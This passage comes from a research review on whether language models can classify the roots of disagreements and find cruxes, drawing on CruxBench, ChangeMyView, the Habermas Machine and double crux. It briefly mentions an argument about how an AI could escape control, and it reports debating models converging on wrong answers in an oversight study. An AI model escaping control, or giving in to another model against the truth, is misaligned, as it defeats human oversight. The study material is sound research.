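This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. It is weaker evidence that the summaries are faithful, because the students didn't compare the arguments with the original interviews. Approving an existing answer is also easier than producing the same one independently. Pastor and Oostdijk found that validators who could see the annotators' work agreed with it more often than the annotators agreed with one another.

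The researchers report no similar human check of the divergences or their types. The evidence for these is agreement between the models. When both workers found the same divergence, they gave it the same type 83–87% of the time, depending on the topic. We calculate that they would have agreed only 26–38% of the time if they had picked types at random in the proportions of the final results. But both workers found the divergence in only 69–74% of cases, so we estimate that they both found it and agreed on its type in about 60% of cases.

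Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance, especially if the models were more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

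DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4.1 come from different companies, which may make shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If all three tend to treat a complaint about fairness as a forecast, comparing their answers won't expose the mistake.

Models can be compared directly with people. *The Homework Wars* (2025) had GPT-4o and human experts classify conflicts between parents and children over homework. The model's chance-corrected agreement was between 0.41 and 0.50 with individual experts and 0.52 with their majority view. The experts agreed with that majority view about as closely as the model did. Current models may do better, and classifying family conflicts differs from classifying premises, but we would learn much more from a similar study of the podcast divergences than from agreement between models.

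### When a disagreement has more than one type

Each divergence is supposed to have only one type, but GPT-4.1 gave two to 20 of the 21,524, such as "factual/forecast". Koçak and colleagues read these cases, judged that they did span two types, and left them out of the analysis of types. They also tried two ways of assigning each case a single type, and neither changed any reported difference by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

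This shows that leaving out the twenty cases didn't distort the totals, but not that mixed disagreements are rare. GPT-4.1 gave two types only when it failed to follow the required format, so many of the divergences with a single label may also be mixed.

One likely example compares Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Zuckerberg imagines AIs joining meetings as realistic team members. Harari calls AI systems that capture human intimacy "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction". The models label Harari's premise factual, so the divergence is a factual root. The researchers call these "facts of a particular kind", about what the systems are and what they are for.

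But Harari's phrase both describes and condemns the systems, much as a thick word does. The two men could agree about everything the systems do to people and still disagree about whether to call them weapons. A dispute over "enables" would be just as hard to classify. A model could reasonably call it causal, definitional or evaluative, and that label would determine whether the council commissioned a study, agreed on a definition or held a vote.

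Disputes about what counts as good evidence don't fit the five types well either. GPT-4.1 sometimes gave them an extra label such as "epistemic", which the researchers recoded as "evaluative". One such dispute was about whether it is valid to assign probabilities to extinction. This question is about how to reason rather than what matters, so a reader who saw the label "evaluative" might try to negotiate when a better argument could settle it.

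Similar disputes can also get different labels. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI could escape control. In one comparison of the two men, the models label this disagreement factual, but the researchers coded a similar one between them as evaluative. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest that disagreements about evidence may need a separate dimension.

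A simple improvement would be to keep both labels when the workers disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree much more on texts that people also disagree about. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which studies public comments on a policy, treats the comments that models disagree about most as making several arguments at once, so that no single label is adequate. If DeepSeek called the dispute over "enables" causal and Claude called it evaluative, the council would learn more from both labels than from GPT-4.1's choice between them.

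### Other systems that classify disagreements

Other systems look for fewer kinds of disagreement. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a model sorts conflicts between written sources into differences of timing, definition, measurement or reporting, with no category for values. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model script a debate between two forecasters and then asks only for factual cruxes.

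An earlier paper, *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), started from people's values, which it estimated from their posts. It found that conflicting values were related to disagreement only in specific cases. One reason is that people don't draw on all their values in every exchange. Oscar, for example, may value order highly but oppose a particular site only because he expects it to fail.

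*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to that of Koçak and colleagues. The system shows how people with six different worldviews, including libertarians, communists and religious conservatives, would interpret the same argument. A language model then classifies the differences between these interpretations as conflicts of values, different definitions, different assumptions, or different priorities among shared values. The assumptions can be empirical or normative, so that category mixes factual and value claims.

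Stieger and colleagues tested whether people found the system useful, not whether its explanations were correct. The 52 people in the larger of two groups rated how understandable its account of the differences was, giving it an average of 4.07 out of 5. Three philosophy students rated how important each of 16 ideological dimensions was to each worldview. In 39% of cases, their ratings differed by at least 5 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that agreeing on a correct answer would be hard.

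The category for priorities covers disagreements that a search for incompatible premises can miss. Frances and Oscar both think that saving lives is good and that disorder is bad, but they weigh the two differently. When they agreed on the forecasts for a site, they disagreed only about these weights. Their letters might still contain the same value premises. Koçak and colleagues' method would detect that the two conclusions conflict, but it would find no value divergence unless Frances and Oscar stated their weights or the models inferred them.

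TruthSplit could describe that dispute as a difference in priorities. But it deliberately holds the factual premises fixed, so it would also look to values to explain the dispute over the original site, even though Frances and Oscar would both change their verdicts there if they exchanged forecasts.

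## Do the cruxes that models name matter to the conclusion?

A list of cruxes can look sensible even if none of them affects the conclusion. Suppose a model reads the two letters and reports that Frances and Oscar disagree about how many people would use the site each day. They may well disagree about that, but it isn't a crux if learning the number wouldn't change either person's verdict. To find out whether a question matters, researchers have looked at whether its answer moves a betting market, whether a model's own forecasts differ over it, and what changes people's minds.

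### How much is an answer worth?

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asks language models for questions that would help to forecast an event. It calls these questions cruxes and scores them by their *value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the event. A crux in this sense only has to change a probability, not reverse anyone's conclusion.

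They measure uncertainty by entropy. For an event with probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the event becomes certain or impossible. Suppose the answer to a question will be yes with probability q, and that a yes would change our probability for the event to p₁ and a no would change it to p₀. Then

Value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

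For example, suppose we think there is a 40% chance that the council will approve the drug-consumption site this year, and a 25% chance that the police chief will endorse it by June. An endorsement would raise our forecast of approval to 70%, and no endorsement would lower it to 30%. The entropy of our forecast is 0.971 bits now and would be 0.881 bits in either case, so the question of whether the chief will endorse the site is worth 0.090 bits. A question that would leave our forecast at 40% whatever the answer is worth 0 bits.

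A question can also score badly even when one of its answers would settle the outcome. If the state banned such sites, the council could not approve one. But if a ban by June has only a 2% chance, the question scores just 0.015 bits, because we will almost certainly learn that there is no ban and hardly change our forecast.

### Questions that move a market

We made up those probabilities. Dai and colleagues took theirs from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They treated the price of a bet as traders' probability for the event. They chose 293 questions that had already been settled, such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of December.

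For each one, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a yes/no question that would have an answer within about a month. Another model then searched the news for the answer and the time it became public. Dai and colleagues compared the average price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

They could see how the price moved after the actual answer, but not how it would have moved after the opposite one. They therefore used a score that needs only the price before (p) and after (p′):

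Score = p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In our example, an endorsement would score 0.265 and no endorsement would score 0.031. An endorsement has a 25% chance, so the value of information is the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.265 + 0.75 × 0.031 = 0.090. The average score over many questions estimates how informative a model's questions are, though one score is weak evidence about a single question.

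| Source of the question | Average score (bits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
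| Random moment | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 |

The "random moment" row averages the score over every hour in the period, so it shows how much the price would have moved around a question answered at an arbitrary time. Only the top three models beat it by more than chance would easily explain, and their margins are small. The last row is an upper limit that no forecaster could expect to reach, because the largest price movements often come from surprises.

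Models' scores correlated at 0.90 with a measure of general capability that combines more than 50 benchmarks. This suggests that newer models would do better, but there were only eight models, and their intervals overlap considerably. Dai and colleagues also scored each answer by the fall in entropy, which has the same expected value but is usually noisier. By that score, GPT-3.5 Turbo came fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth, and no model clearly beat a random moment.

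There is some more direct evidence that the best questions are useful. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models the answers to Opus 4.6's questions, the models' average squared error in forecasting the original events fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

The Louvre question shows how much a score can depend on wording. Opus 4.6's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek's was whether they would arrest and charge one. For someone trying to understand a disagreement about the jewels, these are nearly the same crux. Opus 4.6's question scored 0.135 because the price jumped when the police arrested two people. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests.

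Prices can also move because of unrelated news. And 64% of the models' questions resolved to "no" because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, which seldom moves a price much.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the answers to the models' questions correlated with the outcomes of the original events. The answer was yes in 32% of cases where the event happened and in 30% of cases where it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the questions were uninformative, because the check assumes that a yes always makes the event more likely. A good question about a state ban, for example, would count against the model because a yes would make approval less likely.

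People may be able to find much more informative questions with effort. From 2022 to 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. By their estimates, the questions from the interviews that would be answered in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. We can't compare this result with the models' scores, which are based on price movements rather than forecasters' estimates, and popular questions are also easy to improve on.

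### Does a model know what its own forecasts depend on?

We can't tell from a market price why a model reached its conclusion. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber and colleagues define a crux as a question that a model answers differently across rollouts, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. Suppose a model forecasts many times whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt, and always assumes that the airline is short of cash. Frontier's cash is not a crux, though news about it would probably move a market. How much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters is a crux if the model's answer varies between forecasts and might have changed its conclusion.

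Reber and colleagues collected nine forecasting rollouts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A model read the rollouts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they differed.

Separately, a model tried to predict those questions without seeing any rollouts. For basketball, the model that made the forecasts did this, and it could read all the scouting reports behind them. For the Metaculus events, a different model did it and saw only the question.

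To compare the predicted cruxes with the discovered ones, Reber and colleagues drew 25 from each list and grouped the 50 so that, roughly, two cruxes fell in the same group if answering one would answer the other. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

A crux that is alone in its group cannot count as shared, so the overlap would be well below 100% even for two very similar lists. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed, shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the cruxes many times, and used the average overlap as a baseline. Suppose two predicted cruxes form one group and two discovered cruxes are each alone, so the overlap is zero. There are six ways to assign the labels, and four of them put one crux of each kind in the pair, so one of the three groups is shared. The baseline is 4/6 × 1/3, or 22%.

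| | Overlap | Shuffled baseline | Cases below their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |

The shuffle gives the overlap we would expect if both lists came from the same pool. An overlap below this baseline means that the predicted cruxes resemble one another more than they resemble the discovered ones. It doesn't mean that the predictions were worse than guessing, because the shuffle involves no guessing.

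Predicted and discovered cruxes differ partly in how specific they are. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one discovered crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap in basketball narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

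Letting a model read one finished rollout helped more. In basketball, the cruxes it found in that rollout had an 18.8% overlap with those from the other rollouts, compared with a baseline of 25.1%. For the Metaculus events, the cruxes did about as well as the baseline.

Reber and colleagues are confident about the direction of the result but not its size. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. Most of the models were small, and the program that matched cruxes had been checked against a language model's judgement rather than people's. On Metaculus, the forecasts also drew on web searches that the predicting model hadn't seen. In basketball, two rollouts could disagree simply because they used different scouting reports.

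The most important caveat, which they also raise, is that every crux counts equally. Two rollouts might disagree about those 23 turnovers and still pick the same winner, or pick different winners for some other reason. The discovered list therefore contains questions on which the forecasts differed, but we don't know whether the answers would change the forecasts. A model could miss most of the list and still name the one question that mattered. A better check would be to give the model the opposite answer to each question, rerun the forecast and see whether it changed.

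Even so, a council would learn more about what a model's advice depends on by asking for the advice several times and comparing the reasons it gives than by just asking the model beforehand.

### Can a model tell what will change someone's mind?

Frances wants to know what would change Oscar's mind, not a model's. The Reddit forum ChangeMyView has records of what changes people's minds. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view.

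In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen and colleagues put together 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The researchers didn't ask the models for cruxes, but a reply that changes someone's view has presumably addressed something the view depended on.

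The models' chance-corrected agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, since half of the replies had succeeded. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

The models did about equally well whether the post defended a claim of fact (28% of posts), value (45%) or policy (27%). This is only weak evidence that value disputes are no harder for models than factual ones, because agreement was so low overall that there was little room for a difference. The label also describes the post's main claim rather than the point that changed the poster's mind, which for a policy claim could be either a fact or a value.

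The models' errors depended heavily on the role they were given. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly predicted a change of mind in 38% of all its judgements and wrongly predicted no change in 8%. When it judged as an outside observer, the figures were 9% and 38%. All eight models were more likely to predict no change as observers than as the poster. So a model might predict that Oscar would be persuaded when it plays him, but not when it judges him from outside.

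People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used different words from their post, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of new ideas. The models tended to favour replies that stayed close to the post. If this holds more widely, a model looking for Oscar's crux may give too much weight to what he has already written about and miss a consideration he has never thought of.

These results are a limited test of the models. Some posters were persuaded later in a conversation, or never said they had been, and the models knew nothing about a poster beyond the post. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posters themselves rather than with other people predicting the posters' reactions. A stranger reading the same two texts might not do much better than 59%.

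### Two models looking for a crux together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets two models work through their disagreement together, whereas the models discussed so far had to name a crux or predict a reaction without help from the other side. The paper defines a crux as a disputed premise, step of reasoning or subquestion that explains why two arguments differ.

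They gave two strong models difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects, and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In each of up to five turns, a model read the other's argument, listed every point of conflict, said which model had the better case on each, and kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model, the judge, read their final positions and chose an answer. In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its first answer throughout.

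| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge with independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Judge after the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

Working together was clearly better than debating. Ignoring the discussion and accepting the stronger model's answer would have been slightly better still, but that would have required identifying the stronger model. Working together also lost its advantage over debate when the judge was a more capable model.

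The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer. In roughly a third of cases they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often, switching from wrong to right in 50% of its turns and from right to wrong in 36%.

We doubt that we can learn much about cruxes from these results. The collaborating models could change their answers while the debaters couldn't, and that alone might explain the improvement. The researchers also didn't check whether the conflicts the models listed were what led them to change their answers. To separate the two effects, we would need a version in which the models may change their answers but don't have to look for points of conflict.

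The method also assumes there is a right answer. Suppose one model argues for the site with Frances's values and the other argues against it with Oscar's. If the second gives in, we can't say whether it has corrected a mistake or abandoned the person it was meant to represent. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), when models debating moral dilemmas reached agreement, the values they cited had become 30–60% more similar during the debate, but we can't tell from this whether the agreement was good. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty and, on questions of opinion, reports only whether a model changed its position, not whether it was right to.

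### What happens to value cruxes?

Both tests in which models name cruxes exclude value cruxes. Dai and colleagues told the models to write yes/no questions that evidence could settle by a given date. Reber and colleagues told theirs to look for "an objective, verifiable fact". A model that named "May a city ever assist with drug use?" as a crux would have broken both sets of instructions, and would have scored zero on CruxBench because nobody could look up the answer.

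This is reasonable for forecasts, since whether an airline goes bankrupt doesn't depend on what anyone thinks is right. But a high score on either test therefore wouldn't show that a model can find the crux between Frances and Oscar if that crux is a value question. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the cruxes of requests such as reports and plans, where values would often matter. We found no study that checks whether a model can name the value question that a person's verdict depends on.

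Value of information is also hard to apply to disagreements about values. An arrest can move the price of a bet, but no event would settle how much disorder is worth accepting to save a life. The swap test doesn't need such an event, because it only involves checking whether a verdict changes.

This test is easier to run on real people than it sounds, because nobody has to imagine having someone else's values. We could ask Oscar whether he would support a site that was certain to have the effects Frances expects, and ask Frances about one certain to have the effects he expects. If both change their verdicts, the crux is their forecasts. If neither does, the crux is their values. If only one does, the dispute has no single kind of crux, and a model's answer should make that clear.

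We would then give a model only the two letters, ask it what the dispute depends on, and compare its answer with the writers' own. We would need to include disputes that sound alike but have different cruxes. In the version where both sides expect 3 deaths prevented and 100 incidents, Frances and Oscar could write nearly the same letters as before, with the same complaints about needles and appeals to save lives. A model that named the forecasts as the crux in both versions would be relying on the topic rather than on what Frances and Oscar disagree about.

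We could find out which value is the crux by changing one feature of the site at a time. If Oscar would accept a charity-run site with the same effects, he objects to the city's involvement. If he would accept the city's site in another neighbourhood, he may think his own street has already done its share.

It is hard to get answers we can trust. When we tell Oscar to suppose that there will be only 50 incidents of disorder, as Frances expects, he may still privately expect 150. If he says no for that reason, we will record a value crux where there is a factual one. He may also be thinking of effects that we left out, such as a second site opening next year. Or he may be wrong about himself, as the Californians surveyed about the death penalty may have been.

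We can test what Oscar says about a factual crux by showing him good evidence, but to test a value crux we would have to change what he cares about. We could give him an essay arguing that it is morally acceptable for cities to assist with drug use, but this might also change his factual beliefs, as a purely moral essay did for Liu and Ditto's readers. If he came to support the site, we would have to ask for his forecasts again, and if those had changed too, we couldn't tell which change had persuaded him.

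## What do crux-finding and deliberation tools do with value disagreements?

A researcher testing a model has to find out what Oscar's crux really is, but Oscar and Frances may make progress just by telling each other what would change their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches a procedure for this called double crux, and several groups have since built software that looks for cruxes or common ground.

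### How double crux works

A *double crux* is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Sabien describes five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, either about whether something is true or about how likely it is.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing specific cases. It also helps to argue about what to do rather than what to believe.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists what would change their mind, and they compare lists.
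4. Check the result. Both people imagine the question being settled each way and notice whether they would hesitate to change their conclusion.
5. Repeat, because the first crux often depends on another.

The two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original question. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They can then look for evidence on whether uniforms prevent bullying.

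Frances and Oscar could agree on an if-then statement in their original dispute, because both would open the site on her forecasts and reject it on his. In the version where they agreed on the forecasts, they couldn't, because they disagreed about whether the city should open a site with those effects. So if two people have specified a policy's effects and only one of them accepts the if-then statement, they probably disagree about values.

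Sabien doesn't use the method this way. Sabien assumes that if two moral and intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, which is close to the prediction that Stevenson declined to make. Sabien says that people's views rest partly on principles about what is right or good, so a value could be a crux, but ideally the method ends with a fact that someone can check. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* lists different moral intuitions, such as whether preventing suffering matters more than freedom, among the obstacles to the method. Sabien acknowledges that nobody has formally studied double crux.

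### Is there usually one shared crux?

The main objection to the method is that double cruxes are rare. Most views on hard questions rest on many considerations, and losing one seldom reverses the view. An atheist may think the existence of evil is a strong argument against God, but would probably remain an atheist if the argument failed. A question can also be a crux for only one side, even in our invented dispute, which has only two forecasts. Frances would change her mind if she accepted Oscar's figure for deaths, but Oscar would change his only if he accepted both of hers, so the two forecasts are a double crux only when taken together.

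An instructor who did much to develop the method replies that many considerations often depend on a single assumption. You may have a dozen reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but they would all become irrelevant if you learned you were on the Moon. Similarly, someone may accept everything you say about the harm from climate change and still see no point in cutting emissions, because they think only geoengineering can now help.

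This is probably true of some disputes, but the evidence is the experience of the instructor, who admits that such assumptions may seem common to someone who looks for them. The instructor also agrees that cruxes are often one-sided and thinks the method works best for two people with similar goals who are deciding what to do.

The single assumption can also be a value. If Oscar thinks a city must never assist with drug use, every forecast about the site is irrelevant to him. People may identify a crux like this and then avoid it. A utilitarian and a Kantian arguing about euthanasia may both realise their moral theories are the double crux. But neither expects to give up a moral theory in one conversation, so they sensibly discuss something they might make progress on. A model that read the transcript might then conclude that they disagreed mainly about the facts.

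### A bot for people building something together

Double crux is easier with a facilitator, but most people don't have one. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* describes a chatbot that a small team released in January 2024 to fill that role. The bot used OpenAI's GPT to help two people on Slack or Discord state their reasoning and look for a crux, but left them to work out a solution themselves.

In the team's example, two co-workers disagree about whether to adopt a code of conduct. One thinks it could do harm unless someone enforces it, and the other thinks it would improve the culture even without enforcement. The crux might be whether such codes need enforcement. The team closed the hosted version of the bot in May 2025, though the source code is still available. We found no evaluation of the bot.

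The makers said the tool worked best when people were "trying to build something together". They thought it less useful for conflicting interests, personal ethics and values, or very technical or abstract topics. One reader thought the example of two co-workers and a code of conduct contradicted this advice. The makers replied that both co-workers want a better workplace and disagree only about how to get one. They had meant to warn about cases where, for instance, one person doesn't care whether the workplace is safe.

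A small project can reasonably limit itself to people with shared aims. But to follow the advice, people must already know whether they disagree about values, which is often what they need help to find out. Frances and Oscar, for example, would both say they want a decent city. The makers' own list of good uses includes a disagreement about an organisation's goals for the next year, which could easily be about values. The bot would be more useful if it treated the absence of a factual crux as a finding. It could give the pair the swap test and, if neither changed their conclusion, tell them they seem to disagree about what matters.

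### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Tools for groups usually look for agreement rather than cruxes. Of these, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has the most evidence behind it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Typically, five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The machine uses these predictions to simulate an election and select the statements it shows to the group. The participants rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner. The machine then revises the winning statement, and the participants vote again, without ever talking to one another directly.

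The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by adding a sixth person to each of 75 groups. These mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a skilled one.

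Agreement within the groups also rose by about 8 points on average, measured as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement increased again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. We found no independent replication of these results.

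### Do agreed statements reveal value conflict or hide it?

The researchers measured people's positions on policies, so we can't tell whether a change in position came from their beliefs or their values. Someone might have become more favourable to asylum seekers after reconsidering what a country owes to strangers, or after reading another participant's claim about how many would come. That claim could have been false, because the machine doesn't check facts and the assembly heard no experts.

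The machine selects statements that everyone will endorse, which can easily hide a value conflict. Frances and Oscar would both accept "The city should do what it can to prevent deaths while protecting the people who live nearby" in any version of their dispute. In the version where they agree on the forecasts, they could equally endorse "We both expect the site to prevent 3 deaths and cause 100 incidents a year, and we disagree about whether that is worth it." The second statement would be much more useful to the council, but selecting for endorsement gives it no particular advantage.

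Some evidence suggests that the machine's statements are more than platitudes. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. After the criticisms, the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Still, a statement can represent both sides generously without showing whether they disagree about facts or values.

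Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the risk of bland statements is greater in large groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones, so a system that searches for agreement may favour statements too vague to base a peace deal on.

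In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that common ground could also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." This kind of meta-consensus could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. But the group would still need to know whether Y was a question of fact or value. If they disagree about the number of deaths, for example, they should probably look for evidence before they vote.

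Other critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim for consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what a system optimises already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) would let AI find agreement among positions people have already stated, but not write the agreement for them.

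That would keep people's own words, but it wouldn't solve the vagueness. A search of a thousand letters about the site might turn up universal agreement that "every overdose death is a tragedy", which wouldn't help the council learn what the writers disagree about.

Among newer projects, *Agora* (2026) lets people practise finding consensus with AI personas, and *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, so that they don't have to keep reading and replying. Oscar's representative would need information about his cruxes as well as his opinion, so that it could predict, for instance, whether he would still oppose the site if a new study halved the forecast of disorder.

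### Finding the statement that splits a group

Talk to the City, a program that summarises large sets of comments, has a prototype feature that looks for disagreement. It sorts survey answers or interviews by topic and extracts each person's claims. *Finding cruxes in T3C* explains that a language model then writes a "crux claim" for each topic, the statement that would best divide the speakers into two groups. The model also assigns each speaker to a side and explains why.

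A statement that splits people well isn't necessarily a crux in our sense. If half the letters to the council support the site, "The city should open the site" would split the writers perfectly, but it only restates the question. "The site enables drug use" might split them almost as well, but we still wouldn't know whether they disagree about causes, blame or the meaning of "enables". When the developers tried the feature on essays about AI, one of its crux claims was that society should pursue AI aggressively despite the risks, which is closer to a conclusion than to a reason for one.

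The program also compares crux claims in pairs to find the most controversial ones. For each speaker, a pair scores 1 if the speaker agrees with one claim and disagrees with the other, 0 if the speaker takes the same side on both, and 0.5 if either opinion is unknown. This makes the score depend on wording. If one claim is "The site will do more good than harm" and the other is "The site will do more harm than good," almost everyone will agree with one and disagree with the other. The pair will get nearly the highest possible score, although it contains only one disagreement.

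The feature doesn't label crux claims as factual or evaluative. The developers tried it on at most ten essays and checked some results by hand. In one case, the program assigned a writer to the wrong side because it mistook a view she was discussing for her own. It could make the same mistake with a letter in which Oscar quotes Frances to answer her.

### Asking people for their values

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, built a process for asking people directly about their values, with the aim of finding values that could guide AI models. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in making choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. The process therefore excludes slogans such as "pro-life" and focuses on what a person pays attention to when choosing.

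A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond in a situation, such as when a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. It summarises what each person cares about on a *values card*. One card might be about helping her make her own choice, and another about helping her find someone with more life experience. Participants then say which of two cards is wiser for that situation. These comparisons form a *moral graph*, in which links run from less wise values to wiser ones.

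In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. Many said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

Frances and Oscar both care about saving lives and about their neighbours. The moral graph could show which of these values each considers wiser in this situation, which a search for contradictory premises would miss. But it only ranks the values and doesn't record how much of one each person would give up for the other. Both might say that saving lives is the wiser value and still disagree about how much disorder to accept to save a life.

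The process also doesn't separate values from the beliefs behind a comparison. Someone may prefer the card about experienced advisers because they believe that young people who get such advice regret their decisions less. If they learned this was false, they might choose the other card. Klingefjord and colleagues measured whether people felt represented, which matters for legitimacy but doesn't show whether a card describes what a person's decisions depend on.

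CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, also aims to clarify values. A user discusses a divisive issue one-to-one with a language model that presents an opposing view. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that some moral disputes have no principled middle ground, so people can benefit from understanding the other side's view and their own without moving closer to agreement.

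Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise tools that count it as a success when people become more moderate. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration, they may have reconsidered, but they may also be tired or deferring to the machine. We add that they may have changed their mind about a fact. The researchers recognise that people in such disputes also disagree about evidence and whom to trust, but a tool that treats the dispute as moral from the start could help Oscar articulate his values without revealing that he opposes the site because of a forecast.

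### Mapping the argument

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that lets one person discuss a question with two language models while a third manages the conversation. A fourth model keeps a running summary, lists of points of agreement and open questions, and a map of the claims and the reasons for them.

Twelve people tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All said it helped them consider several perspectives, and eleven said they would like to use such a system again. The study had no comparison group and didn't check whether the lists and maps were accurate. The list of open questions doesn't separate factual questions from value questions, so "How many deaths would the site prevent?" might appear beside "How much disorder is a life worth?" with nothing to show that only the first needs a study.

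Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* doubts that argument maps help at all. Suppose a map links "Lockdowns hurt the economy" to "Lockdowns are bad." To get from the first claim to the second, we need to know how large the harm is, what the benefits are and how to compare them. Some people also object to lockdowns on civil rights grounds, however the harms and benefits compare. This seems a good criticism of maps that leave the comparison out. A map that included it as a premise would show people the value question, though it would not help them answer it.

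The essay's other objection is that few people want to argue carefully, so it is hard to find users for these tools. A council that already has to read a thousand letters may be more likely to use them than people arguing online.

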